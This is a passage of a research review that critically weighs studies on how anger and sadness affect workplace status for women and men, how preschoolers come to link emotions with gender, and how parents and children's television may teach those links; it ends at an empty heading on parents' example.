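Gaertig, Barasch and colleagues (2019) ran seven studies with 4,027 people for *When does anger boost status?* to test whether the effect of anger on status depends on how strong the anger is. In the most realistic study, 168 people came to a laboratory for what they thought was a drinks tasting. Two of the people at the table were actors. One knocked a cup of cola over the other's phone, and the owner reacted either mildly ("Unbelievable") or by raising his voice and asking "What's your problem?" Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted each person to lead their group in a contest for prize money. The phone's owner averaged 2.52 when mildly angry and 1.92 when very angry.

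In another study, 554 people read survey answers from a man whose co-worker had spilled coffee on his clothes. He reported one of five levels of anger or sadness. Mild anger gave him more status than mild sadness or no information about his feelings. Strong anger gave him less status than either. Further studies showed that strong anger harms status less when the provocation is serious.

These results limit Tiedens's finding to mild anger. They show little about the penalty for women, because the angry person in both studies was a man. Women might start to lose status at milder levels of anger than men do.

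Porat and Levy Paluck (2024), in *Anger at work*, compared women with men in four preregistered studies of 3,852 American adults. Participants in Study 1 imagined a meeting where someone breaks a rule by opening a laptop. A colleague, called either John or Amanda, objects and says that this makes them "just so angry" or "just so sad". Participants thought the angry colleague deserved less status than the sad one (5.58 against 6.37, d = 0.35), although they guessed that the angry colleague already held a slightly higher position.

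Study 2 added a colleague who objected calmly. The calm and sad colleagues got about the same status and the angry one got less, so people were penalising anger rather than rewarding sadness. Sadness over a laptop is a little odd, though, and participants seem to have thought so too, because they rated the sad colleague's anger at 5.55 out of 9.

The last two studies used a job interview in which the applicant describes losing a client after arriving late to a meeting. In Study 3, a colleague had caused the delay by stopping for a personal errand, and the applicant's anger did not affect their status. In Study 4, traffic had caused the delay, and anger lowered the applicant's status. This fits the idea that people forgive anger when someone has clearly done wrong, but the studies tested the two causes in separate experiments.

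Porat and Levy Paluck's result may differ from Tiedens's partly because their characters were angrier. They frowned, narrowed their eyes and raised their voices, whereas Tiedens's applicant only said that he had felt angry. If Gaertig and colleagues are right, that difference might be enough to turn a gain into a loss.

Porat and Levy Paluck overstate one result when they write that people consistently see angry workers as less competent. They give competence ratings for only two of the four studies, and the angry workers scored lower in only one.

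### Do women pay more than men?

In Porat and Levy Paluck's first three studies, it made no difference whether the character was John or Amanda. Their Study 4 is the most similar to Brescoll and Uhlmann's Study 1, and the table compares the status ratings from the two studies.

| Applicant | 2008 study (69 people) | 2024 study (842 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry man | 6.47 | 5.89 |
| Sad man | 4.05 | 6.61 |
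| Angry woman | 3.75 | 6.45 |
| Sad woman | 5.02 | 6.65 |

In the 2024 study, anger lowered the man's score by 0.72 points and the woman's by 0.20. The researchers conclude that people punished angry men the most, but the evidence for this is weak. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers had set a limit of 0.4% because they were making many comparisons.

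The evidence against the 2008 pattern is much stronger. Porat and Levy Paluck calculated that if the combined effect of gender and emotion were as large as in 2008, a study of 50 people would detect it four times in five. They had 842 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction. Small studies often exaggerate effects, because only an unusually large difference can be distinguished from chance, and journals are more likely to publish a clear difference than a null result. Some unpublished research that Porat and Levy Paluck cite also failed to find the penalty.

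They don't think the beliefs have changed. Participants in Study 4 agreed more that showing anger at work is masculine (3.83 out of 7) than that it is feminine (2.83). For sadness, the order was reversed. So participants could hold the stereotype without penalising a woman for breaking it, at least when judging a stranger in a written story.

*The Surprising Power of Sadness in Workplace Conflict*, a working paper by Aungle, Zhang and colleagues, also supports this. It asked 570 people about Alex, an investment bank analyst who has to work through the night because a colleague didn't do his share. Alex either responds angrily, telling him firmly that this isn't acceptable, says that it was saddening, or stays silent. People gave the angry Alex about the same status whether Alex was "she" (9.11 out of 11) or "he" (8.86). The paper's text describes a small status advantage for men, but its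 averages are higher for the woman in all three versions.

This is an easy test for an angry woman to pass, because the researchers had tried three kinds of anger on an earlier group and kept the one people liked best, in which Alex is calm and stresses wanting a good relationship. They dropped the version in which the analyst yells, so the study can't show whether people forgive a woman for yelling as readily as they forgive a man.

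In *Favorable Evaluations of Black and White Women's Workplace Anger* (2021), McCormick-Huhn and Shields found that people gave angry white women more status than angry white men. They collected their data during the #MeToo movement, when many women were speaking publicly about sexual harassment, which may have made women's anger seem more justified.

Several studies still find a penalty for women who show anger. In the most informative, *Workplace Anger Costs Women Irrespective of Race* (Marshburn, Cochran and colleagues, 2020), 630 Californian students read a short summary of a job applicant, which ended by noting that the applicant "became angry" or "became sad" when challenged by a co-worker. The researchers combined ratings of status, power, independence and salary into one score, in which 0 is about average. Angry women scored −0.24, compared with 0.05 for angry men, 0.13 for sad men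 and 0.11 for sad women. The gap between angry women and angry men was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is much smaller than in 2008 but not trivial.

Students rated angry applicants of both sexes as more competent than sad ones, so they marked the angry women down without thinking them less able. Marshburn and colleagues suggest that likeability may matter more when people judge women than when they judge men, but they did not measure it, so this is a guess.

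These results may conflict because participants knew different amounts about the event. Marshburn and colleagues' students read a single line about a challenge from a co-worker and had to imagine why the applicant was upset. Readers of the other stories knew what the person was reacting to. If people blame a woman's character mainly when they have no better explanation, the penalty should appear when they know least. But Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's students knew the reasons and still called more of the women than the men emotional.

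Women who show anger can lose influence as well as status. Pacific Standard's *Anger Reduces Women's Ability to Influence Others* describes an experiment in which people discussed a question in a group where one person disagreed with everyone else. When a man in that position got angry, the others began to doubt their own opinion, but when a woman did, they became more confident in it. Only 7% of participants changed their minds, so the anger mostly affected how sure people felt. Research on angry leaders is divided, and *Dimensions of Leader Anger Expression Unveiled* cites one study that favours women supervisors and another that favours men.

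*Who respects an angry woman?* (Tierney, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues, 2025) is a large re-examination of how gender and emotion affect status. It pooled the work of many researchers, including Uhlmann. The Indian School of Business lists the paper without its findings.

On the published evidence, people probably penalise women more than men for anger in some situations, such as when they know little about its cause. The difference is much smaller than the 2008 figures suggest, and the large studies by Porat and Levy Paluck show no sign of a general difference. Even an occasional penalty could discourage women from showing anger, since a woman deciding whether to speak up in a meeting doesn't know how her colleagues will react and may not want to risk it.

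### Does the penalty depend on race?

The early experiments did not mention the applicant's race. Porat and Levy Paluck treat both those experiments and their own as studies of white people's anger. The penalty may be different for women of other races, since stereotypes differ by race. Americans often stereotype Black people as aggressive, so they might find a Black woman's anger less surprising or hold it against her more.

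Marshburn and colleagues gave their applicants names such as Jessica Miller, Latoya Moore, Jennifer Chen and Anna Hernandez, and stated each applicant's race. The table shows the women's status scores.

| Applicant | Angry | Sad | Cost of anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | −0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Black woman | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Asian woman | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Latina woman | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

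Anger lowered the score in every group, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, but each average comes from only 31 to 44 students. Anger lowered white women's scores by 0.29 more than Black women's, and the margin of error on that difference is nearly 0.5, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The penalty could be the same for both groups or much larger for white women, so the title's "irrespective of race" is stronger than the evidence supports.

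Stating the applicants' race outright may also have made some students careful. The students gave Black applicants more status overall than white or Asian ones, and gave angry Black men the highest score (0.41). Employers may behave differently. In unpublished research that Porat and Levy Paluck cite, racially prejudiced white men judged angry Black men more harshly than angry white men, while other participants did not.

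McCormick-Huhn and Shields found that angry Black women, like angry white women, got more status than angry white men. But they did not compare angry Black women with calm ones, so people may have been rewarding the women's anger or simply not punishing it.

Researchers have also studied dominance, which people can show without anger, as when a manager calmly gives a blunt order. In a 2012 study by Livingston and colleagues, people gave white women less status as leaders when they were dominant towards an employee than when they were supportive, but gave Black women the same status either way. One explanation was that the stereotypes of Black people and of women conflict, so a dominant Black woman doesn't clearly break either. Later researchers often cited the study as evidence that Black women escape backlash.

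*Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,996 adults as a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. Dominance lowered the status of Black women, and also that of white women and men. This contradicts the idea that Black women are protected from this penalty, and resembles Porat and Levy Paluck's finding that people marked down both sexes for anger. The study doesn't show directly how people treat a Black woman's anger.

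### Men who show sadness or fear

There is much less evidence that people penalise men for sadness, although "boys don't cry" is among the best-known rules about emotion. In the first study of Brescoll and Uhlmann (2008), a sad man got far less status than an angry one. But the study had no calm applicant for comparison, so the gap may reflect the reward for men's anger more than a penalty for their sadness.

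Later experiments have found almost no penalty for men who show sadness. Marshburn and colleagues found that students gave sad men the same status as sad women and angry men. In Porat and Levy Paluck's Study 4, the sad man and the sad woman scored within 0.04 points of each other, and in Study 2 a sad colleague of either sex did as well as a calm one.

Aungle and colleagues found that people thought sadness was more appropriate from a woman than from a man (10.20 against 9.45 out of 11), a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. They also liked the sad woman somewhat more. But they still thought it was more appropriate for the man to say he was sad than to say nothing (7.90).

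In all of these experiments the man says he was sad or speaks quietly with a pained look, and he never cries. Aungle and colleagues wrote one version in which the analyst visibly holds back tears. Participants rated it as less appropriate than composed sadness (8.57 against 9.89), but the story did not indicate the analyst's sex, and the researchers dropped this version before the study that compared women with men. That study therefore did not test tearfulness, which is the display that the rule for men is mainly about.

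*The meaning of tears*, one of the few studies of how people judge crying women and men, concludes that which sex seems emotional depends on the social context. People may therefore judge a man who cries at work differently from one who cries with his partner, which an experiment set only in an office can't show. Day and Henniger (2022), in *The Effect of Angry and Sad Facial Expressions*, found that how warm and competent sad men and angry women seemed depended on race. The abstract of their conference poster doesn't give the direction of the effect.

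There is even less evidence on fear. None of these experiments included a frightened man or woman. Men may well hide fear because they expect people to think less of them for showing it, but these experiments didn't test whether people would.

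## When do children learn the associations, and what do stories and screens show them?

Many children associate anger with boys and sadness with girls by about age four, before they start school. They associate fear with girls by about five, though more weakly than some researchers suggest. Children seem likely to learn these associations from books and television, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

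### Angry boys and sad girls

In *Children's Stereotypes About Sex Differences in Emotionality*, Birnbaum, Nosanchuk and Croll (1980) tested children's stereotypes without asking them what boys and girls are like. They showed 24 Canadian children aged three to five 17 drawings of faces with dog ears. The experimenter said she couldn't tell whether the puppies were boys or girls, or how they felt, and asked the child to help.

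For each child, the researchers looked at the puppies the child had called angry, for example, and worked out what share the child had also called girls. A child who saw no connection should call about half of them girls. The researchers also showed the faces to 45 university students. The table shows the average shares.

| Emotion that the person saw | Puppies that children called girls | Puppies that students called girls |
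|---|---|---|
| Anger | 6% | 29% |
| Happiness | 78% | 62% |
| Sadness | 76% | 63% |
| Fear | 81% | 58% |

Of the 24 children, 23 called most of their angry puppies boys, and none called most of them girls. Twenty called most of their sad puppies girls. The figure for fear comes from only nine children, because the other 15 never said a puppy was afraid.

The children may have held fewer stereotypes than the table suggests. A child whose only rule is that angry puppies are boys, but who wants roughly equal numbers of boys and girls, would call most of the other puppies girls, whatever they seem to feel. The drawings could also have influenced the answers. An angry face looks a little like a man's, so a child might call an angry puppy a boy without holding any stereotype.

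Some children seem to have reasoned from themselves and their families. One said "I'm sad and I'm a girl", and another said "My daddy's a boy and he's angry." The students' answers followed the same pattern as the children's but were less extreme, and their answers about fear could have been due to chance. Since other studies find that adults think women are more fearful, the puppies are probably a poor test of the stereotype about fear.

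In a 1992 study by psychologists in Arizona, 67 preschoolers rated how often and how strongly boys, girls, women and men feel anger, sadness and happiness. The children had stereotypes about what people feel, not only about what they show. The stereotypes were strongest for sadness, which the children seemed to think males lack. They thought that both sexes can be angry, but that males feel more anger.

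In a 2008 study, 70 American preschoolers heard short stories about a boy or a girl and said how the character felt. Some stories had one obvious answer, as when a friend is about to move away. Others could make a child either sad or angry, as when a friend promises to share a cookie, forgets, and eats all of it. The children were more likely to see boys as angry and girls as sad when the story was ambiguous. Adults similarly rely on gender most when a face is halfway between anger and sadness.

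Gender can also affect children's answers when the emotion is clear. Widen and Russell (2002), in *Gender and Preschoolers’ Perception of Emotion*, told 80 four- and five-year-olds the same stories about either a boy, Judd, or a girl, Suzy, and showed each character with the same facial expressions. Boys were more likely to say that Judd was disgusted than that Suzy was. Girls tended to say more often that Suzy was afraid than that Judd was, but this difference was weaker and could be due to chance. Each effect appeared only when children judged a character of their own sex, which fits the theory that children learn most about their own sex first.

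Martin (2025), in *The Effect of Preschoolers Gender Stereotypes on Their Emotion Understanding*, studied 73 three-year-olds and found that, contrary to the usual pattern, girls with stronger gender stereotypes were more likely to call sad puppies boys. But these girls were also more likely to call puppies boys in general, which may fully explain the result.

None of these researchers asked about pride, so it is unclear when children start to associate it with boys. Birnbaum and colleagues chose their four emotions because earlier work had shown that preschoolers understand them.

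### Who is afraid of the spider?

The most detailed evidence on fear comes from Greece, where Kelesidou, Bonoti and colleagues (2024) tested 120 children for *Gender‐stereotypical attribution of fear and fearlessness in preschool children*. There were 20 boys and 20 girls at each of ages three, four and five. In one story, Elena and Giannis are reading a book when they see a spider. The experimenter asked each participant which of the two was afraid and allowed only one choice. Other stories involved a worm, a dark bedroom and a rough sea. For half of the stories, the experimenter asked which character was *not* afraid.

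The children also did a drawing task, which let them answer without words. Each sheet showed something that might frighten a child, such as a mouse or a dark forest, next to a frightened or neutral face that could belong to either sex. The experimenter asked the child to complete the drawing so that anyone could see whether it was a boy or a girl, which most three-year-olds can do, for example by adding hair.

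Each child made eight choices, four in the stories and four in the drawings. The researchers counted a choice as stereotyped if it made the frightened character a girl or the fearless character a boy. The table shows the children's scores as percentages. A child who guessed would score 50% on average.

| Age | Stereotyped choices in stories | Stereotyped choices in drawings | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
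| 3 | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| 5 | 59% | 61% | 60% |

The five-year-olds made an average of 4.8 stereotyped choices out of eight, where guessing would produce 4. The three-year-olds averaged 4.2, barely distinguishable from guessing. The five-year-olds differed reliably from the three-year-olds, but the four-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group. Boys and girls gave equally stereotyped answers.

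Kelesidou and colleagues conclude that preschoolers stereotype fear and fearlessness equally, because their scores on the two kinds of question were almost the same (1.13 and 1.14 out of 2). But the scores would also match if the children had guessed at both. The five-year-olds' results are better evidence of a stereotype, because they differ clearly but modestly from the 50% expected from guessing.

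Another study suggests that the association with fear is weak at three. In *Women are expected to smile*, Portengen, Junge and colleagues (2024) measured three-year-olds' brain activity while they looked at photographs of adults. The children's responses differed between happy men and happy women, but not between frightened men and frightened women. This is only indirect evidence, since a child could know a stereotype without the measurement detecting it.

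Children may come to associate fear with girls partly through the idea of bravery, by learning that heroes are boys and that heroes aren't afraid. Kelesidou and colleagues cite research in which five-year-olds already thought that courage involved a lack of fear. They also cite a 1983 study by Albert and Porter, in which children aged four to six assigned traits such as fearlessness to a male doll.

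### Does making children choose exaggerate the stereotype?

Kelesidou and colleagues list the forced choice as a limitation, because a child who thought that Elena and Giannis were both afraid had no way to say so. But the forced choice doesn't by itself push the average towards the stereotype. Children with no opinion would choose the girl about half the time, which moves the average towards 50%.

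A forced choice can't measure how strong a belief is. A child who thinks girls are slightly more likely to fear spiders may choose the girl every time, and so will a child who thinks no boy is ever afraid. A score of 60% could therefore come from many children with a mild belief or a few with a rigid one.

A forced choice might even hide some stereotyping. If children had guessed independently on all eight questions, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.35 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 2. The published standard deviations are lower, at 0.18 for the three-year-olds, 0.31 for the four-year-olds and 0.22 for the five-year-olds. One possible reason is that children tried to be fair, choosing a boy after choosing a girl. This would bring all scores closer to the middle, including those of children who held the stereotype.

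In *Gender stereotypes in preschool*, Landvogt and Lenhart (2026) asked 104 German and Austrian children aged three to six questions such as who fights or who is beautiful. The children answered by pointing to one of five pictures, which showed four boys, three boys and a girl, two of each, a boy and three girls, or four girls, so they did not have to choose only boys or only girls. The researchers took the words for these actions and traits from German children's books and kept those that adults had rated as clearly masculine, clearly feminine or neutral.

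For the masculine and feminine words on which children broadly agreed with adults, the children gave these answers:

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Only the expected sex | 46% |
| Mostly the expected sex | 11% |
| Both equally | 22% |
| Mostly the other sex | 8% |
| Only the other sex | 14% |

Children therefore often give extreme answers even when they can choose a mild one. Older children were more likely to say "only" the expected sex and less likely to say "only" the other sex, while the use of "equally" hardly changed with age. This suggests that many children switch straight from the unexpected answer to the expected one, without a stage of mild belief. If that is also true of fear, the rise with age in the Greek study was probably not caused by the forced choice. But both studies compared different children at each age, so neither followed any child's answers over time.

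The children did not reliably assign sobbing to girls, although adults had rated it as very feminine. On a scale from 1 (only boys) to 5 (only girls), sobbing averaged 3.22, and shrieking, which adults also considered feminine, averaged 2.52, on the boys' side. Most kindergarten children see boys sob and shriek every day, which may be why they are slow to adopt adults' beliefs about crying. Children did call the sad puppies girls, but a child can believe that girls are sadder without believing that only girls cry.

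Landvogt and Lenhart also found that girls learned gender stereotypes earlier than boys. At just over four, girls' answers were more stereotyped than boys', but by just over five there was no clear difference. The girls' stereotypes peaked at about five and a quarter, and older girls were more likely to answer "equally". This fits a theory by Trautner and colleagues that children first learn what goes with each sex, then apply it rigidly, especially between ages five and seven, and later become more flexible. Children's beliefs may therefore be more rigid at five than at ten.

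Beliefs about emotion may come earlier than some related beliefs. Schmader and Baron (2025) report in *Who Cares About Caring?* that children over six associate caring values with girls, while younger children favour their own sex. If children associate fear and sadness with girls before they associate caring with them, they probably don't first infer emotions from caring roles, contrary to what social role theory would suggest. However, the order is uncertain because the studies asked different children different questions.

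### What do books and television show?

Children could learn these associations from their parents, from watching other children, or from stories. To show that children learn them from stories, researchers need evidence that the stories contain the pattern and that children who see it come to believe it.

The evidence about picture books is thin and old. Birnbaum and colleagues cite Czaplinski's 1972 analysis of award-winning picture books for the claim that female characters are more emotional than male ones. That claim is about emotion in general and doesn't cover which emotions each sex shows. Adults read picture books aloud to small children, so what a child hears may differ from what is printed.

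In the most relevant count for television, male characters showed more happiness, sadness, anger and fear than female characters. Martin (2017), in *Gender and Emotion Sterotypes in Children's Televison*, counted displays of these emotions in four entertainment programmes and four educational ones. According to NewsLab, the programmes were for children aged 3 to 11, on networks such as PBS, Nickelodeon and Disney. Martin had expected male characters to show more anger, but female characters to show more fear and sadness.

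The likely reason is that most of the programmes had more male characters. Suppose a series has 20 male characters who show fear 30 times in total, and 10 female characters who show it 20 times. Male characters show fear more often overall, but the average is 1.5 times per male character and 2 per female character. A researcher could truthfully report either that the series shows fear more often in males or that its female characters are more fearful on average.

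It isn't clear which of these a child would notice. Children who remember frightened characters will mostly remember males, while those who form an idea of a typical girl may notice that girls are frightened more often. Martin also found that entertainment programmes tended to show emotions that go against the stereotype, such as fear in a male character. But if most characters are male, they will provide more examples of fear even if they are no more fearful than the females.

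Programmes for older children may fit the stereotype better. PsyPost's *Television programs for 8- to 12-year-olds may skew their concepts about gender* (2013) describes research by Ashton Lee Gerding and Nancy Signorielli, who found that action-adventure programmes portrayed men and boys as brave. Bravery isn't an emotion, but children who connect it with not being afraid could learn something about fear from these programmes.

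Television can also teach children what people approve of, through the way characters treat each other. In *The Transmission of Gender Stereotypes Through Televised Patterns of Nonverbal Bias* (2022), Lamer, Dvorak and colleagues looked for this in 12 popular American children's programmes, including *iCarly* and *Johnny Test*. From each programme they chose a typically feminine girl, a less feminine girl, a typically masculine boy and a less masculine boy, and took nine ten-second clips of each. They removed the sound and hid the chosen character, leaving only the other characters visible. Fifteen adults then rated how warmly the visible characters behaved towards the hidden one.

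Characters treated the more stereotypical girls and boys better than the others, averaging 4.03 against 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. Friendlier behaviour by the stereotypical characters did not explain the difference, since another group of adults rated them about as warm as the others (4.37 against 4.30). The difference in treatment is small, but children may see it thousands of times. Lamer and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that the average American eight-year-old watched about four hours of television a day.

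### Do children learn from what they watch?

Lamer and colleagues then ran two experiments to see whether girls learn from how characters treat each other. The first included 68 girls aged six to eight, and the second 91 girls aged six to ten. Each girl watched 24 silent clips from the programmes. In one version, other characters were warm to stereotypical children and cold to the rest, and the other version reversed this. The girls then rated statements such as "My parents would be upset if they saw me acting like a boy" from 1 (definitely not true) to 4 (definitely true). The researchers used these ratings to measure how feminine the girls thought other people wanted them to be.

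The clips affected only some of the girls. The researchers expected the effect to depend on how well a girl could read faces, since the characters' reactions were often subtle, so they tested this ability with photographs of children showing strong and weak emotions. Among girls who read faces well, those who saw the traditional version felt more pressure to be feminine, by about 0.36 points in both experiments. The difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment but was in the second, which the researchers had preregistered.

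Girls who were poor at reading faces showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, which could be chance. By a rough calculation from the published results, the version made a difference of less than 0.1 points for girls of average ability. It would be misleading, then, to say the clips changed what girls in general thought.

The clips had no direct effect on the girls' own preferences or behaviour. In the first experiment, girls who saw the traditional version were no more likely to play with a tiara than with a truck, to want a feminine career, or to choose a feminine toy to take home. In the second, girls recorded videos introducing themselves to other girls, and the version they had watched did not affect how warm or competent they seemed in them.

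The girls who felt more pressure behaved in more feminine ways, whichever clips they had watched. They spent more time with feminine toys in the first experiment and came across as less competent in their videos in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that children are guided by what they think others expect. But the girls answered the questions about pressure after they had played with the toys or made the videos, so their behaviour could have influenced their answers. Another possibility is that girls with strict parents both feel more pressure and prefer feminine toys.

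The experiments also exaggerated what children see on television, because the researchers made the two versions from the clips in which each character was treated best or worst. In the traditional version with girl characters, the stereotypical girls' treatment averaged 5.57 and the other girls' averaged 2.55, a gap more than twelve times as large as in the original programmes. Children might learn more slowly from the weaker pattern in real programmes over years of watching, or not notice it among everything else on the screen.

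The lesson in the clips was about being feminine or masculine in general, not about which emotions belong to which sex, so the experiments can't show that television teaches children that girls are afraid and boys are angry. They do suggest how children could learn display rules, since a child who sees people turn cold towards a boy who cries might conclude that boys shouldn't cry. Neither experiment included boys, who may respond differently from girls.

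Subtle reactions are also unlikely to explain how preschoolers learn these beliefs. Lamer and colleagues note that children don't read faint expressions of fear or sadness as well as adults do until they are about seven to ten, and their clips affected only girls who were good at reading faces. The children who called angry puppies boys were three to five. If television taught them this, it was probably through obvious displays of emotion, such as a father shouting or a girl screaming at a mouse.

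Researchers could test whether cartoons teach children to associate fear with one gender by randomly assigning preschoolers to watch cartoons in which either the girl or the boy is afraid, and then asking them which child in a new story is afraid of the spider. Any difference between the two groups would then be due to the cartoons or to chance. Correlations can't settle the question, because children who watch a lot of television may also have families that differ in other ways, including in what the parents say about boys and girls. This limits what can be concluded from a study cited by Lamer and colleagues, in which four-year-olds who watched more television were more likely to believe that other people think boys are better than girls.

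## Do parents teach girls and boys different emotions?

Parents seem to teach girls and boys slightly different lessons about emotion, but nobody has shown that these lessons change what children feel. Mothers use about as many emotion words with sons as with daughters, though they may say different things about sadness. In some studies, fathers react differently to daughters and sons. There is less evidence about fear and hardly any about pride.

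Parents' wishes for a child before it is born could affect how they talk about emotion, how they react to it and what example they set.

### How much do parents talk about emotion?

Aznar and Tenenbaum's *Gender Comparisons in Mother-Child Emotion Talk* combined 34 samples with 3,649 children, most of them American, and found that mothers used only slightly more emotion words with daughters than with sons (d = 0.04). The true figure is plausibly between −0.05 and 0.13, so a difference as large as 0.2 is unlikely. The study tested a common assumption among psychologists that mothers talk more about emotions with daughters. Many have also assumed that children learn from this that emotion is a female subject.

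Aznar and Tenenbaum also looked for moderators, which are conditions that make a difference larger or smaller. They tested the child's age, the language, the place, the activity, whether the study was about gender, and where it was published. None had a reliable effect. The results of the 34 samples varied about as much as chance alone would produce, so there was little variation for a moderator to explain.

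The exception was the 16 samples in which mothers and children talked about past events. Their average was also close to zero (0.06), but their results varied more than chance would predict, and the true average could be as high as 0.27. The best-known claims about sadness and anger come from studies of such conversations.

Counting emotion words can also miss what a parent is teaching. A mother who tells her daughter "You were sad, come here" and her son "Don't be sad" has used one emotion word with each. Aznar and Tenenbaum did not analyse the content of what mothers said, and they left out fathers because too few studies had observed them.

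### What do they say about sadness and anger?

Fivush (1989), in *Exploring Sex Differences in the Emotional Content of Mother-Child Conversations*, recorded 18 American mothers talking with their two-and-a-half-year-olds about past events. Two pairs never mentioned emotion, which left eight girls and eight boys. "Angry" and "mad" made up 21% of the negative emotion words that mothers used with sons, but no mother used either word with a daughter. "Sad" and "cry" made up 54% of the negative words with daughters and 14% with sons, though this difference could be due to chance.

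The result for anger is striking, but it rests on only about a dozen uses of anger words. Seven of them seem to come from a single conversation, which Fivush quotes, about why the *Sesame Street* character Big Bird was angry. The child must have been a boy, since no mother said "angry" to a girl. Several mothers of sons must have used anger words for the difference to be statistically significant, but most of them can have done so only once or twice.

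In conversations with sons, 70% of mothers' negative emotion words referred to the child, compared with 27% in conversations with daughters. Girls in this study therefore heard less about their own bad feelings than boys did, which doesn't fit the idea that mothers encourage daughters to dwell on sadness.

In later work, Fivush found that mothers talked longer about sadness with daughters and comforted them more, but talked longer about anger with sons. When the child had been angry with someone, mothers accepted retaliation from sons but encouraged daughters to repair the relationship. If this happens after every quarrel with a friend, sons may learn to act on their anger, while daughters may learn to treat it as a problem to fix.

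The finding about sadness has held up better than the one about anger. Fivush and colleagues later asked the mothers and fathers of 21 children, aged about three and a half, to discuss a happy, an angry, a sad and a frightening event with their child. Both parents made more emotional remarks about the sad event to daughters than to sons. But according to *Gender Differences in Mother-Child Conversations About Shame and Pride* (Pohárnok and Láng, 2021), the same study found no gender difference in how parents discussed the causes of anger or fear.

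All of these studies were small and involved white middle-class American families. Pohárnok and Láng also cite a study that found no reliable difference in how mothers discussed an upsetting event with sons and daughters aged about three and a half to four.

Of the studies here, only Pohárnok and Láng's provides direct evidence on pride. They asked 54 Hungarian mothers and their children, who were nearly six on average, to talk about one time the child felt proud and one time the child felt ashamed. Boys had longer conversations with their mothers, who asked them more open questions about both emotions. The researchers had expected longer conversations about shame with girls and no difference for pride. The results suggest that mothers talked differently with boys in general, rather than teaching them something specific about pride.

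### Calling the angry child "he"

Parents can also link an emotion to one sex without meaning to. In *Fathers’ and Mothers’ Emotion Talk With Their Girls and Boys*, Van der Pol, Groeneveld and colleagues (2015) gave 317 Dutch families a picture book without text. Four of its eight drawings showed only a child's face, which could be a boy's or a girl's and looked angry, afraid, sad or happy. Each parent went through the book separately with each of their two children, aged about two and four, and again a year later.

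Parents discussed each emotion about as fully with sons as with daughters. But they often called the child in the drawing a boy or a girl, and the choice depended on the emotion. The table shows how often they used each label with their two-year-olds.

| Drawing | Fathers: "boy" | Fathers: "girl" | Mothers: "boy" | Mothers: "girl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry child | 34% | 13% | 30% | 15% |
| Sad child | 16% | 27% | 18% | 19% |
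| Happy child | 9% | 32% | 9% | 25% |

Parents often used neither label, which is easy in Dutch. Both parents strongly linked anger with boys, and the link was equally strong a year later. The link between sadness and girls was weaker. Among these mothers it had almost disappeared, although mothers and fathers of the younger children did not differ reliably.

The researchers left fear out of this analysis because parents might already have decided that the child was a boy before they saw the frightened face. An earlier drawing in the book showed a child in swimming trunks, afraid to jump into the water.

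They also checked that features such as hairstyle did not explain the labels, by showing another 71 people each drawn child with all four expressions. This check can't rule out that parents said "he" partly because an angry face looks a little like a man's.

Sons and daughters heard mostly the same labels, so this isn't a case of parents treating them differently. The labels could still teach both sexes that anger belongs to boys, as preschoolers in the puppy experiment seemed to believe, but it's unclear how much children learn from them. Endendijk, Groeneveld and colleagues (2014) note in *Boys Don't Play with Dolls*, a related study of 304 of the families, that researchers have found only weak links between parents' beliefs about gender and their children's.

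### How do parents react to a sad or angry child?

Chaplin, Cole and Zahn-Waxler (2005), in *Parental socialization of emotion expression*, watched 60 children play a game with their parents at age four and again at six. They distinguished submissive emotions, such as sadness, from disharmonious ones that put a person's own interests first, such as anger. Girls showed more submissive emotion than boys. Fathers paid more attention to submissive emotion in girls than in boys when the children were four, and more attention to disharmonious emotion in boys than in girls when they were six.

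The more attention parents paid to a child's submissive emotion at four, the more of it the child tended to express later. This fits the idea that attention encourages children to keep showing an emotion, but a child who is easily saddened at four may attract more attention and still be easily saddened at six. The differences also appeared at only one age for each emotion and mainly in fathers, so with only 60 children they could well be due to chance.

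An experiment by Cassano and Zeman, which Aznar and Tenenbaum describe, gives better evidence about fathers. The researchers told parents of American children aged eight to ten that their child managed sadness either as well as other children that age or worse. Fathers were more dismissive of a son's emotions if they had heard that he managed sadness worse. What fathers heard about daughters made no difference, and mothers treated sons and daughters alike. Because the researchers chose what to tell each parent, the child's real behaviour can't explain the fathers' reaction.

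University of Guelph's *Mothers push gender stereotypes more than fathers study reveals* (2019) describes a study of nearly 600 parents of children aged 8 to 12. It measured their implicit attitudes, which people may not know they have. Thomassin, a psychologist at the Canadian university, expected parents to be more accepting of sadness in daughters and of anger in sons. Instead, mothers viewed both emotions more favourably in daughters, and fathers showed no preference.

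The headline of University of Guelph's *Mothers prone to gender stereotyping* (2020) is misleading, because preferring anger in girls goes against the stereotype. The mothers may have viewed girls more favourably, whatever the girls were feeling. The article also suggests that boys may learn to hold back tears around their mothers but not their fathers, though an attitude test can't show how a parent treats a crying child.

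Some parents may treat sons and daughters differently while most do not. *Engendering Emotional Difference* (Sibley, 2015) found that, among mothers of sons, those who considered emotions dangerous were more likely to dismiss or punish their child's negative emotions than those who did not. They were also more likely to do so than mothers of daughters. An average over all mothers would mostly hide this difference.

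Researchers who group all negative emotions together can also find a difference in how parents treat girls and boys when there is none. According to *Emotion Socialization Under One Roof*, a paper on Chinese adolescents, earlier studies show that parents comfort children more when they are sad than when they are angry. Suppose parents comfort any child 80% of the time for sadness and 40% of the time for anger. If a girl is sad 60 times and angry 40 times, her parents will comfort her 64 times. If a boy is sad 40 times and angry 60 times, his parents will comfort him 56 times. The parents follow the same rule for both children, but a researcher who counted only "negative emotions" would conclude that they are kinder to daughters.

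*Connections between Parental Emotion Socialization and Internalizing Problems in Adolescents* cites research in which parents were more likely to play down or control sadness and fear, in particular, when the child was a boy. But most such studies take place under controlled conditions, and Sperling and Repetti (2018) point out that researchers don't know how well those conditions match daily life. A father who knows that a psychologist is watching may be more patient with a crying son than he would be at home.

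### What do parents show by example?

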